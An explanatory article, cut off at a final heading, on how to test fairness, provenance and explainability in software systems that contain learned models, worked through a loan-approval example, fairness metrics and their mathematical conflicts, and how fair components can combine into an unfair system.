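# Testing fairness, provenance and explainability in software that contains machine-learned models

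## What system-level testing means for software with a learned model

System-level testing means entering data where a product's users enter it and judging the final output. Software engineers have done this for decades, but it is harder when part of the product is a learned model, a program whose rule for turning inputs into outputs comes from examples instead of from a programmer. The difficulty matters most when the product helps make decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a job interview. Laws, contracts and company policies often require such products to treat groups fairly, keep records that let someone trace a decision, and explain their outputs.

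To make a learned model for lending, a data scientist collects records of past loans, each with facts about the borrower and whether the borrower repaid. A training procedure then adjusts the numbers inside the model until its predictions for those loans come close to what happened. After training, the model can score an application from a new borrower. The training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets how heavily a short employment history counts against that borrower.

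The model is one component, or separately testable part, of a larger system. The system is the whole product that produces a decision: models, ordinary code, data feeds, settings and the people who act on the outputs. The model's share of the system varies. *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (Nahar, Zhou, Lewis and Kästner, 2021) contrasts tax software with a small added audit predictor and a sales forecaster that is nearly all model and sends its predictions by email. Ordinary code usually makes up most of the system. In *The Product Beyond the Model*, Nahar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) examined 30 open-source products and counted on average 971,000 lines of ordinary code and 23,000 lines for training and running models. The two kinds of code were often not cleanly separated, and in 12 of the 30 products developers frequently had to change both together.

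### One loan application, from form to notice

A lender's system might have seven parts: an application form, a minimum-income rule, a credit data feed bought from another company, a scoring model, an approval threshold, a loan officer who can override the result, and a notice to the applicant.

A loan applicant enters her income, her job, her address and the sum she wants. The income rule, a line or two of ordinary code, compares her income with a fixed minimum. She meets it; otherwise the system would have refused her at once, without running the model. The system sends her name, date of birth and address to the credit data company, which matches them to a file and returns her open accounts and missed payments. The scoring model combines that file with her answers into a score, an estimate of how likely she is to repay. The approval threshold, a setting that a manager can change without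 touching the model, turns the score into a provisional yes or no. Her score falls just short of the threshold, so the provisional answer is no. A loan officer reads the result and could override it, but lets it stand. The system then writes her a notice of refusal with the main reasons.

A component test checks one of these parts alone. For the income rule, a tester enters an income just under the minimum and checks that the rule rejects it. For the scoring model, a data scientist runs the model on past loans not used in training and counts how often its predictions were right. In a system-level test, the tester fills in the application form, follows the application through the feed, the model and the threshold to the officer's screen, and judges the decision, the stored record and the notice. Integration tests fall between these two levels. They join a few components and check that data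 passes correctly from one to the next.

Some faults appear only when components are combined. Suppose an application form asks for monthly income, but the data scientists trained the model on yearly income. The form works and the model passes its accuracy test, yet applicants get wrong scores. One data scientist told Nahar and Lewis's team about a similar mismatch, in which the product team and the model team had different assumptions about the inputs and found out only late in the project. Similarly, a system may be unfair even if each of its components passes a fairness test.

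The distinction also applies to products that use a large language model, which is trained on vast amounts of text and writes replies to instructions. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) separates model-level evaluation, which measures a model's abilities with standard benchmarks, from product-level evaluation, which covers the interface, the workflow and the setting in which people use the product.

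### The test oracle problem

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex, age or disability, that the law or a requirement forbids using as a basis for discrimination. The loan form may have no field for it, but a tester needs to know or estimate it to compare how groups are treated.

Provenance is the record of which data, code, model, settings and people produced a result. For the refused applicant, it would include her answers, her credit file on that day, the model version, the threshold in force and the officer's name. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, list other items auditors may want, including training configurations, validation results and an inventory of the software's components.

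An explanation is an account, written for a particular recipient, of why the system gave an output. The reasons in the applicant's notice are one explanation. A breakdown of the score on the officer's screen would be another, and its content could be different.

Testing any of this requires a test oracle, a rule for deciding whether an observed result passes or fails. For the income rule, the oracle is the lender's written policy. The scoring model seldom has a comparable oracle, because no document gives the right score for a given applicant, and a lender who could write one would have little need for a model.

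The outcome of a single loan is limited evidence of whether the model's score was sound. If the lender grants the loan and the applicant defaults, the score may still have been sound, since some people with a high chance of repaying will default. If the lender refuses her, nobody learns whether she would have repaid. Data scientists therefore judge models on averages over many past cases, which leaves open how good the average has to be. Several of the model builders Nahar and Lewis's team interviewed had trouble telling when a model was good enough to hand over.

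The problem is worse when the output is text. *Beyond the Comfort Zone* (Nahar, Kästner and colleagues, 2024) studied teams at Microsoft that were adding language models to products. One interviewee said the hardest question was "What is a bug?" and recalled many arguments over it. In the accompanying survey, 29.6% of respondents confirmed that the lack of a specification was a problem, and 36.7% confirmed that judging correct answers was subjective. Both groups are minorities, which suggests that many developers find some working standard, though not necessarily a good one.

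Fairness adds another difficulty. *Fairness Testing* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 100 papers, points out that a fairness oracle has to consider inputs and outputs from different groups together, whereas an ordinary oracle checks one output for one input. Researchers have also proposed many definitions of fairness, some of which cannot hold at the same time. The survey defines a "fairness bug" as any imperfection that makes the actual fairness conditions differ from the required ones. The required condition depends on the definition the developers adopt, so two competent teams could test the same loan system and disagree about whether it has a bug.

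Provenance tests give clearer results, because the tester either can or cannot establish which model version scored the applicant. For explanations, a tester can easily check that the notice contains a reason, but it is much harder to check that the reason is the true one.

### Dividing the tests between component and system

Nahar and Lewis's team published the codebook for their interviews as a supplement to their study. A codebook lists and describes the topics that researchers use to label passages of a transcript. One entry covers fairness, privacy and accountability, and it splits evaluation into two parts. Its items on fairness, provenance and explanation are divided between them as follows.

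| Quality | Evaluating the component | Evaluating the system |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Fairness tests of the model; constraints on protected values in the data | Fairness tests of the whole system |
| Provenance | Versioning of code, model and data | Whether provenance tracking works |
| Explanation | Use of explainable algorithms | Whether someone can explain an output or interpret the results |

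In the codebook, data scientists lead testing at the component level and testers lead it at the system level. The testers are to consult software engineers, data scientists, domain experts, lawyers, operators and managers. The teams must first agree on which data count as protected and how much fairness, explanation and tracking they expect.

Most entries in the component column are means to an end, and the entries in the system column test whether that end was achieved. A lender can keep every version of its code, model and data and still be unable to tell which version was used to refuse an applicant, if the system did not store the version number with the decision. It can also choose a scoring model simple enough for anyone to follow and still send a misleading notice, if a loan officer overrode a provisional approval and the notice lists reasons drawn from the score. In both cases the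 component work was necessary, and a test of the component would have passed.

The researchers drafted the codebook from 15 papers and refined it during the interviews. It shows how they divided up the subject but contains no test procedures or pass marks, so it is limited as a guide.

### Who tested the whole product in 2021

To study how data scientists and software engineers work together, Nahar, Lewis and their co-authors interviewed 45 people from 28 organisations, for 30 to 60 minutes each, about software with learned models that was in production or on its way there. Twenty-three of them worked mainly on machine learning and nine on software engineering. The researchers recruited mostly outside the biggest technology companies, which made up six of the 28 organisations. They compared the interviews with 61 papers and sent the interviewees a draft, and all ten who replied generally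 agreed with it. They interviewed no clients and few managers, and in several organisations they heard only one person's account.

Often no team was clearly responsible for testing the whole product. People on model teams often told the interviewers that their job ended when they delivered a model with a measured accuracy, and that they were not responsible for integration tests or product quality. In several organisations the product team also had no plan for testing the product with the model inside it, and at most tried it out informally. Some established software companies gave the task to a quality assurance department that had no experience with such products.

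After release, only 11 of the 28 organisations collected any telemetry, the data that running software sends back about its use and behaviour. A lender without telemetry could not tell how often its officers override the model, or whether approvals have changed since launch.

The requirements that model teams received partly explain this. They mostly concerned accuracy, data security and privacy. Two participants reported receiving fairness requirements, and nine said fairness was not yet a concern for them. The products included circuit-board analysis, warehouse forecasting and crop analysis, where protected attributes rarely arise. None was a lending system, and interviews at banks might have gone differently. The figures count people who raised or confirmed a point in conversation, so they are poor estimates of how common a practice was across the industry.

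### Evidence since then

Those interviews are at least five years old. Later studies are relevant to the same gap, but they drew on other kinds of organisation and used other methods, so they cannot be compared to show a trend.

Nahar and colleagues studied 30 open-source products and found tests of ordinary functions in 23, tests of the model in eight, checks on incoming data in two and monitoring of the model in one. They found no evidence of practices aimed at fairness or safety. Testing of the model was neglected more than testing of the ordinary code, although the usual complaint is the reverse. The sample is weak evidence about regulated businesses, because 27 of the products made no attempt to earn money and the products ranged from a phone keyboard to tools for making deepfakes.

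Many teams now build on a language model that another company trained and runs. The 19 practitioners whom van der Maden and colleagues interviewed between February and May 2025 mostly worked this way. They evaluated complete products, including the interface, the instructions to the model (the prompt) and the retrieval of documents. They relied heavily on human judgement. Seventeen collected feedback from users, 15 worked with domain experts, and 12 began with "vibe checks", informal trials guided by intuition. Thirteen used some automated tests, but none had found these as reliable as they wanted.

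Their main trouble was that, when the product failed a test, they could not tell whether the prompt, the retrieval or the model was at fault, so they did not know what to repair. The situation in 2021 was nearly the reverse, when teams had measurements of the model but few of the product. A system-level test can detect a fault that component tests miss, but locating the fault takes component tests as well. One interviewee had partly solved this by tying each test to a written requirement, so that a failure at least showed which requirement the product had broken.

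In a survey at Microsoft by Nahar and colleagues, 76.6% of respondents confirmed that testing was manual and laborious, and 40.4% reported problems when they moved to a new model. One interviewee described having to "go through everything again" after such a change. The researchers also found some teams that had automated their tests from end to end. The survey went to 12,878 people and drew 332 responses, 182 of them about language models, so the percentages describe a self-selected group inside one very large company.

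The newest studies concern agents, products in which a language model chooses successive steps and acts through other software. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measured how thoroughly developers test the ordinary code that handles a model's output. The threshold and the notice generator in the loan system are code of this kind. Across ten widely used agents, the developers' tests ran on average 44% of the lines of this code and 41% of its branches, the points where a program can go one way or another. Line coverage ranged from 5% in one agent to 93% in another, which suggests that good coverage is possible and that many teams have not made it a priority. The researchers also planted artificial faults in the code, and the developers' tests caught about a third of them. Tests that the researchers generated found 122 bugs, 88 of them new.

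A test can run a line of code without checking a whole task. Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, examined 157 open-source agent projects and found mostly conventional checks that basic functions work, with few tests that followed a risky situation from beginning to end. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), who mapped 262 papers in *Beyond Component Testing*, argue that this omission is more serious for agents, because failures often arise from interactions among the model, its tools, its stored memory and its users. They also present a sharper form of the oracle problem, in which no table of inputs and outputs can capture a goal such as "escalate appropriately" because the goal depends on context and plays out over time.

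Tools for provenance have multiplied. Nirujan and colleagues reviewed 44 studies and found audit logs, provenance records, monitors that detect changes in data, and automatic checks that block the release of models without proper documentation. Most of these mechanisms cover one stage of a model's life, and few of the studies tested them in realistic production settings. A lender could adopt several of them and have a full record of how it trained its scoring model, but not of what the loan officer saw on her screen when she let a refusal stand.

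## Turning fairness, provenance and explainability into requirements a test can fail

If a lender's policy says only that its loan system must be fair, traceable and explainable, no tester can show that the system has broken the policy. A requirement becomes testable when it states the quantity to measure, the population to measure it on, the threshold between a pass and a fail, and the point in the system at which to measure it.

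As a simple example, "The system must answer quickly" is too vague to fail, but it becomes testable when rewritten as "At least 95% of applicants who submit a complete form see a provisional answer within ten seconds, timed in their browser." Timing in the browser matters because a tester who timed the scoring model alone would miss a slow credit data feed.

### Fairness as a rate

Most group fairness requirements compare one rate between groups, and they differ in which rate they use. In the formulas below, P(approved | group 1) is the share of applicants in group 1 whom the system approves. Demographic parity requires equal approval rates:

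P(approved | group 1) = P(approved | group 2)

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed two alternatives that take repayment into account. Equal opportunity compares only the applicants who would repay:

P(approved | would repay, group 1) = P(approved | would repay, group 2)

Equalized odds keeps that condition and adds the same one for applicants who would default:

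P(approved | would default, group 1) = P(approved | would default, group 2)

No real system meets these equations exactly, so a requirement needs a tolerance. *Fair Sequential Selection Using Supervised Learning Models* (2021) allows the two rates in equal opportunity to differ by at most a chosen amount, γ. If γ is 0.05 and the lender approves 80% of the men who would repay, it must approve between 75% and 85% of the women who would repay.

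The same paper uses US credit scores for 133,165 white and 18,274 black people. Among people who had not defaulted, a larger share of black people than white people scored below every cut-off. A lender that used one cut-off would therefore not achieve exact equal opportunity unless it approved or refused everybody. Hardt and his co-authors propose a separate cut-off for each group, which raises legal questions.

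The impact ratio divides one approval rate by another:

impact ratio = P(approved | group) ÷ P(approved | most-approved group)

The four-fifths rule sets a threshold for this ratio. It comes from US hiring guidelines, which generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as a sign of adverse impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). The guidelines apply the rule mainly to the whole selection process and let agencies ask about individual components only in listed or unusual circumstances.

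Testing the ratio of two approval rates can give the opposite result from testing their difference. Approval rates of 5% and 3% are only two points apart, but their ratio is 0.6, which fails the rule. Rates of 90% and 75% are 15 points apart, but their ratio is 0.83, which passes. With few applicants, a ratio can also fall below 0.8 by chance.

Individual fairness compares pairs of people instead of groups. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, assume a distance d(x, y) between any two applicants, close to 0 if they are alike for the purpose of the loan and close to 1 if they are very different. Mx stands for the chances of each outcome that the system gives applicant x, and D for the difference between two applicants' chances. The requirement is that, for every pair,

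D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y)

If two applicants are 0.1 apart and one has a 70% chance of approval, the other must have a chance between 60% and 80%.

A system with a fixed threshold gives each applicant a chance of approval of either 0 or 1, apart from any variation the loan officer adds. It breaks the requirement whenever two similar applicants fall on opposite sides of the threshold. A tester can avoid this by comparing scores instead of decisions. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) takes this approach and adds a small tolerance, τ. The drawback is that the tester is then measuring a component instead of the whole system. The paper also notes that no sample can guarantee the condition for every pair in a population, though a single bad pair is enough to fail it.

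### When fairness requirements conflict

Suppose 1,000 people in each of two groups apply for loans, and 500 in group 1 and 200 in group 2 would repay. A perfect predictor approves exactly those 700 people. It meets equal opportunity because it approves everyone who would repay, and it meets equalized odds because it also approves nobody who would default. It fails demographic parity because its approval rates are 50% and 20%, which give an impact ratio of 0.4.

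To reach parity with the same number of loans, the lender would have to approve 350 people in each group. Even if it could predict perfectly who would repay, it would refuse 150 people in group 1 who would have repaid and lend to 150 in group 2 who would default. Equal opportunity would then fail, because the lender would approve 70% of the people who would repay in group 1 and 100% in group 2.

Hardt and colleagues count this against demographic parity, and they add that a careless lender can satisfy it by choosing borrowers well in one group and badly in the other, so long as the percentages match. The best reply is that the difference between the 50% and the 20% may result from how past lenders treated group 2. If people in that group default more often because they were charged higher interest, a requirement based on repayment takes the effects of that treatment as given, while demographic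 parity does not.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that a similar conflict affects scores. They considered three conditions, which for a loan system would be:

- Calibration within groups: of the applicants in each group whom the model gives a 70% chance of repaying, about 70% repay, and likewise for every other score.
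- Balance for the positive class: applicants who would repay have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: applicants who would default have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold together only if the model predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates, meaning that the same share of each group would repay. Even a score that only nearly meets all three requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies to a loan officer's estimates as well as to a model's.

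Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved a related result for yes-or-no classifications. It arose from a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. The tool's maker, Northpointe, answered that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups, a property called predictive parity. Chouldechova showed that the two findings were compatible, and that some imbalance in the errors was unavoidable. Her argument rests on one equation:

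FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of a group who reoffend. PPV is the share of high-risk ratings that prove right. FPR is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool rates high risk, and FNR is the share of reoffenders whom it rates low risk. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their FPRs must differ. In the data, which covered 6,150 defendants in one Florida county, 51% of black and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With equal PPV and FNR, the equation gives black defendants an FPR about 1.6 times that of white defendants.

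*Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) gives two exceptions to the result, equal base rates and a tool that produces no false positives, but lenders can rarely count on either.

If its model is good enough, a lender can still require any two of these rates to be equal across groups, but not all three: the share of good borrowers approved, the share of defaulters approved, and the share of approved loans that are repaid. In the example with 500 and 200 good borrowers, suppose the system approves 60% of those who would repay in each group, and 80% of the loans it approves in each group are repaid. It then approves 300 good borrowers and 75 defaulters in group 1, and 120 good borrowers and 30 defaulters in group 2. Equal opportunity and predictive parity both hold. Equalized odds does not, because the system approves 15% of the would-be defaulters in group 1 and under 4%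 in group 2.

### A fairness requirement for the loan system

A complete requirement might read:

> In each calendar quarter, among all people who submit a completed application form, the lower of the approval rates for women and men shall be at least 0.8 times the higher, calculated from the final decisions in the notices sent.

The quantity is the impact ratio, and the population is everyone who completes the form. The value 0.8 is only an example. The point of measurement is the notice, so the count includes people whom the income rule rejected before the model ran and reflects every decision that a loan officer changed. Counting at the scoring model would miss both.

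Equal opportunity would be harder to require at that point because it depends on who would have repaid, which is unknown for refused applicants. A data scientist can run the current model and threshold on past loans with known outcomes, but an earlier version of the system approved all of those borrowers. An equal opportunity requirement is therefore more practical for the scoring model, with its population specified as past borrowers. A lender could adopt both requirements, as long as nobody presents the result for past borrowers as a result for applicants.

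Neither requirement identifies the cause of a failure. Hardt and colleagues proved that situations with different causes, which people might judge differently, can produce identical figures for groups, decisions and outcomes. If the ratio were 0.7, the loan system would fail, but the lender would still have to find out why.

### Provenance as questions about a past decision

"The system shall log all decisions" is a poor provenance requirement, because a log with nothing in it but dates would pass. A better starting point is what an applicant, an auditor or a court might ask about an old decision. For the woman whose application the lender refused, the questions could be:

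- What did she enter on the form, and when?
- Which credit file did the data company match to her, and what was in it that day?
- Which versions of the income rule and the scoring model ran, and on what data had the lender trained that model?
- What was her score, what was the threshold, and who had set it?
- Which loan officer handled the case, what was on the officer's screen, and did the officer change the result?
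- Which reasons appeared in her notice?

The requirement can then refer to the list:

> For any notice sent in the past five years, a staff member who did not build the system shall be able to answer every question on the list within one working day, using only the notice and stored records.

This test measures the share of questions answered, and it passes only if all of them are. A strict threshold makes more sense here than for fairness, because an applicant who disputes a refusal gains nothing from good records about other people.

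A tester cannot check every notice but can draw 50 at random and fail the system if any question goes unanswered. This test is fairly weak, because a system with gaps in the records of 6% of its decisions would still pass about one time in 20.

The sample should come from the notices, because a sample from the decision log would leave out any decision missing from the log. It should also include people the income rule refused, because a record-keeping tool attached to the model would have no record of them.

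A complete answer can still be wrong, for instance if the system stored the wrong version number. Checking for this requires another test, such as replay, which runs the old decision again from its records.

### Explainability requirements

Explanations are harder to specify because different people need different ones. *From Quality Properties to Practice* (Obaidi, Droste and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier research to list what an explainability requirement has to settle: who needs the explanation, in what context and form, in how much detail, and what acceptance criterion it must meet. The loan system would need separate requirements for the applicant and the officer.

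| To settle | Refused applicant | Loan officer |
|---|---|---|
| When | With the notice of refusal | Before confirming or overriding the result |
| Form | Plain sentences | A panel beside the score |
| Detail | The main reasons, each tied to a fact she can check | Every input that moved the score by more than a set amount |
| Acceptance criterion | Readers can identify the reasons | Officers notice errors that a tester has planted in the inputs |

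The guideline itself covers the next step, wording the requirement. A requirement should have ten properties: unambiguity, clarity, understandability, verifiability, readability, structuredness, singularity, objectivity, terminological clarity and completeness. Several of these overlap, but the accompanying instructions are practical. Writers should avoid words such as "appropriate" and "intuitive", give measurable criteria, put one aspect in each requirement, and state the actor, the trigger, the system's behaviour and the expected outcome. This advice would improve a fairness or provenance requirement just as much.

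For the applicant's notice, a requirement along these lines might be:

> When the system refuses an application, it shall send a notice giving the main reasons. To test the notices, 50 adults who have never worked in lending shall each read one notice drawn at random from the past month's refusals. At least 40 of them shall correctly pick out their notice's reasons from a list of ten.

Obaidi and colleagues would probably split this in two, because sending the notice and making it understandable are separate aims. They also distinguish three ways to meet a need for explanation: a direct reply to the user, an explanation inside the product, and a change to the product that removes the need. As an example of the third, a lender that printed its minimum income on the application form would have fewer refusals to explain.

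To derive the guideline, the researchers screened 70 papers and kept eight. They interviewed three software developers, who added no new properties, and merged the candidate properties into a list of 21. Twenty practitioners then rated each property's usefulness and chose the five most important and the five least important. The researchers selected ten that scored well and checked them against the interviews and an international standard for requirements. They left out correctness, which they defined as whether a requirement matches what people actually need. It was among the most popular choices, but nobody can judge it from a requirement's wording.

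The evaluation compared two ways of applying the guideline, by hand and with a tool the researchers built, so it did not test whether the guideline itself helps. The tool uses a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to draft and check requirements against the guideline. Six practitioners each wrote three requirements by hand, with the guideline in front of them, and then three with the tool. The average time fell from 1 minute 51 seconds to 1 minute 25 seconds, but everyone used the tool second, so practice may account for some of the gain. Ratings by eighteen developers showed no significant difference in quality.

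The tool also let through the kind of untestable requirement that the guideline is supposed to eliminate. One requirement was for explanations that would make a mathematics app "easier to understand", but it didn't specify which parts were confusing or how anyone could check. A stronger language model might have caught this.

None of the ten properties concerns whether the explanation is true. The loan requirement above has the same gap, since a notice with clear but false reasons would pass. Truth is central to *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026), which sets out an overall requirement of explainability and nine more specific ones, covering matters such as presentation, content, timing and scope. One is correctness, which means that an explanation must follow from provably correct models of the system and its surroundings. Another, "goodness", combines correctness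 with a measurable gain in the recipient's understanding. The paper then adds both to its definition of an explanation, so false information would no longer qualify as one.

A lender would have trouble fully meeting Leue and colleagues' correctness requirement. It can work out exactly how the scoring model reached a score, but it has no provably correct model of a loan officer who overrides that score. Leue and colleagues acknowledge that complete correctness is a problem for models of a system's surroundings. They also want explanations to work for any representative of the target group, but they give no measure of understanding or pass mark. Their only trial uses two invented traffic scenarios, and they do not present their list of requirements as complete.

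Leue's team identifies properties an explanation should have, and Obaidi's team shows how to word a requirement so that someone can check it. For the loan system, their work suggests also requiring that each reason in the notice match a factor that, according to the stored records, counted against the applicant. A tester could check this only if the lender had also met its provenance requirement.

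### What teams do in practice

Few teams seem to write fairness requirements this specific. For *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (2025), de Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues interviewed 22 people at one large South American software company in June and July 2024. Nine were data scientists, four were testers, and most of the rest were designers and programmers. They worked on four projects: a sign-language translator, predictive models for the energy industry, a language model for education, and facial recognition.

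The interviewees said they tested whether the product worked for different kinds of people, whether the model behaved consistently on unfamiliar inputs, and whether the training data represented everyone. Their methods were mostly improvised. They ran repeated trials and adjusted the model after each one, altered images or generated artificial data to fill gaps, and compared versions of the product with different users.

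They named accuracy, precision and recall, which measure how well a model performs but help assess fairness only if someone computes them for each group. If a group makes up 5% of applicants, a model can be wrong about every applicant in that group and still be 95% accurate overall. One interviewee similarly warned that accuracy can hide a model's real performance when the data are unbalanced.

The study points to several reasons why teams had not settled on a fairness metric. Practitioners found the published definitions hard to interpret and had no clear guidelines for choosing among them. Some lacked data on the groups they would have compared. Others were under pressure to deliver quickly, or had nobody on the team with relevant experience. Data scientists and programmers did most of the checking, so testers, who might have asked what counted as a failure, had little part in it.

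These interviews lasted only 15 to 25 minutes and took place at a single company, and none of the projects involved lending. The researchers used a language model for the first pass over the transcripts and checked a fifth of the extracted quotations by hand. The findings nevertheless fit with the scarcity of fairness requirements in the interviews by Nahar and Lewis's team, since a team that has never received such a requirement has little reason to choose a metric.

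### Who should set the threshold

Suppose a lender's finance department would accept an impact ratio of 0.7, a group representing applicants wants 0.9, and the data scientists can build a system that meets either threshold. Statistics cannot determine which one to use. Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend how to handle conflicts between definitions of fairness, and Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. If nobody else chooses the threshold, whoever writes the test will choose it, and that is usually a data scientist with no particular authority to do so.

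One answer is to take the decision away from the lender. Dwork and colleagues expected a regulator to impose the distance used in individual fairness, or a civil rights organisation to propose it, and they wanted it to be public and open to revision. They assume that the company classifying people may not be trustworthy. They admit that obtaining this distance is among the hardest parts of their scheme. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) raises the same difficulty and mentions an alternative that involves a human arbiter.

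Outside authorities can also change their positions, as they have on the four-fifths rule. On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives legal advice to the US government, concluded that the guidelines containing the rule rest on an unconstitutional reading of employment law. The Justice Department said the guidelines had pressured employers to discriminate by race. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that by October the agency responsible for the guidelines had sent the White House a proposal to withdraw them for review.

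The four-fifths rule comes from guidelines on hiring, so a lender that uses its 0.8 threshold is borrowing it. The rule might soon no longer exist, which would leave a requirement to "comply with the four-fifths rule" with nothing to refer to. If the lender had instead written down the number 0.8 and its reasons for choosing it, it would still have a test, though it would need to ask its lawyers whether to keep it.

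A number fixed from outside also does not account for circumstances, and de Souza Santos and colleagues note that suitable thresholds depend heavily on context. It would be more workable for a named senior manager at the lender to choose the threshold, subject to any legal minimum, after hearing from both applicants' representatives and the finance department. Data scientists would estimate what each option would cost and whom it would affect. The manager should decide before anyone sees the test results, because there are enough fairness metrics that a team choosing afterwards could probably find one its system already passes.

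People who argued for a different fairness measure should still be able to see how the decision disadvantages them. If the lender in the earlier example chose equal opportunity, it could report a pass on that requirement and publish the impact ratio of 0.4 next to that result.

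## How fair components can form an unfair system

Suppose 100 people in group A and 100 in group B apply for loans. The income rule passes 80 people in group A and 50 in group B. The scoring model and threshold then approve 60% of the remaining applicants in each group, or 48 people in group A and 30 in group B. A data scientist who tested the model on the people it scored would find equal approval rates and an impact ratio of 1. But the impact ratio for the whole system is 30 ÷ 48, or 0.625, well below four-fifths.

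If applicants have to pass several stages in order, and each stage's approval rate counts only the people who reached it, the system's ratio is the product of the stages' ratios, here 0.625 × 1. A system can therefore break the four-fifths rule even if each stage satisfies it. For example, two stages with ratios of 0.85 give the system a ratio of 0.72.

Testing each component on all applicants, including those who would never reach it, can still miss unfairness in the system. Suppose the income rule would pass half of each group and the model would approve half of each group. In group A, both components accept the same people, so the system approves 50%. In group B, the two decisions are independent, so the system approves 25%. Neither component shows a gap between the groups, but the system's impact ratio is 0.5.

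*Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) gives a general condition for two fair components to form a fair system. Suppose the components decide independently, and a person has probability p of passing one and p′ of passing the other. If two groups have the same average p and the same average p′, their combined approval rates are equal only if the average of p × p′ is also the same. Testing each component separately does not measure p × p′. The paper derives the condition for people who need just one of the two approvals, but it also holds for people who need both.

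### Two offers competing for one space

Most of Dwork and Ilvento's results concern individual fairness, the requirement that similar people have similar chances. Their main example is online advertising, where several advertisers may want the same space.

Take a bank website with room for one advertisement, either for a credit card or for a home loan. Ana and Ben are equally suited to the loan, and the loan department wants to show each of them its advertisement with probability 0.5. The card department wants to show its own to Ana with probability 0.2 and to Ben with probability 0.8. This is fair as long as the two of them differ by at least 0.6 on whatever measure of similarity applies to the card. If both departments want the space, the card wins. The loan advertisement therefore appears only when the card department has passed the visitor over:

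Ana: (1 − 0.2) × 0.5 = 0.4

Ben: (1 − 0.8) × 0.5 = 0.1

Ana is four times as likely as Ben to see the loan, though both departments followed a fair policy. The proof for this simple case takes one more line. Let a and b be the card department's probabilities for Ana and Ben, and q the loan department's probability, which has to be the same for both because they are equally suited to the loan. The difference in their chances of seeing the loan is

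(1 − a)q − (1 − b)q = q(b − a)

Individual fairness requires this to be zero. It is not zero whenever q is above zero and the card department treats the two differently.

Dwork and Ilvento prove a more general version that holds whatever rule decides who wins the space. For any two tasks where similarity is a matter of degree, some pair of individually fair policies becomes unfair when they compete. Not every pair does. For example, a card department that treated everybody alike would cause no trouble. Dwork and Ilvento still expect the problem to be common, and cite research in which ads meant to be gender-neutral reached men and women unevenly because other advertisers were competing for some people's attention.

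An employer could also produce this effect deliberately. If it wanted to hire men for a technical job, it could advertise a team management job so heavily to women that few of them saw the advertisement for the technical job. Dwork and Ilvento compare this to the illegal practice of steering minorities towards worse credit cards.

A test that compares only broad groups can miss unfairness to a smaller group within them. In another of their examples, sellers of household goods outbid an employer for advertising space shown to new mothers. The employer notices that too few women see its job advertisement and raises its bids for women. The advertisement then reaches more women who are not new mothers, until men and women see it at equal rates, but new mothers still rarely see it.

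Their remedy, RandomizeThenClassify, removes the competition between departments. The website first picks one department at random, using the same probabilities for every visitor, and then only that department decides whether to show its advertisement. If each department is picked half the time, Ana and Ben both see the loan with probability 0.25. Ana sees the card with probability 0.1 and Ben with probability 0.4, a smaller difference than the one that was already acceptable. The departments do not have to coordinate or change their policies.

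The method leaves more advertising space empty. The probability that the website shows any advertisement falls from 0.6 to 0.35 for Ana and from 0.9 to 0.65 for Ben, a third fewer advertisements in total. With ten departments picked equally often, each would get a tenth of the showings it could have had alone, which few businesses would accept. The method also can't be used in a process like the loan system, where an applicant must pass both the income rule and the model, so the lender can't pick one of them at random.

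### Combining several yes-or-no decisions

Someone who needs a loan usually cares whether at least one lender approves it. Suppose two lenders use the same fair policy, which gives one applicant a 50% chance of approval and a much weaker applicant a 1% chance. If both people apply to both lenders, their chances of getting at least one loan are 75% and about 2%. The gap between their chances grows from 49 percentage points to 73, which is more than their difference in qualifications allows.

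With enough lenders the gap closes again, because almost everyone is eventually approved. But with approval chances of 50% and 10% at each lender, the gap stays above its original 40 percentage points from two to eight applications. Dwork and Ilvento note that repeated credit checks can lower a borrower's credit score, so applying to many lenders can itself do harm. Equally qualified people also end up with different chances if one has time for five applications and the other for two. Dwork and Ilvento prove that two fair policies stay fair in this kind of combination if each gives every applicant at least a 50% chance, but many lenders would be stricter than that.

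When an applicant needs every decision to be favourable, a 50% minimum no longer helps. If two independent checks each pass one applicant with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.5, the applicants' chances of passing both checks are 0.81 and 0.25, so the gap grows from 40 percentage points to 56.

Such checks often have different purposes, so it is unclear what fairness should mean for the whole system. Dwork and Ilvento describe a university that admits ten equally able students, two of whom can pay the fees and eight of whom need financial aid. The aid office offers every student a full package with the same probability, which looks fair. But the two who can pay will attend anyway, while the other eight will attend only if they are offered aid. The admissions and aid offices each treated the students fairly by their own standards, but someone still has to decide which standard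 applies to attendance.

Combining components can also make a group test raise a false alarm. Suppose everyone in one group has a 75% chance of approval, while half of the other group has a 50% chance and the other half is certain of approval. The average is 75% in both groups. If everyone applies twice, the average chance of at least one approval becomes 93.75% in the first group and 87.5% in the second, although no two people's chances have moved further apart.

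### Decisions that depend on other applicants

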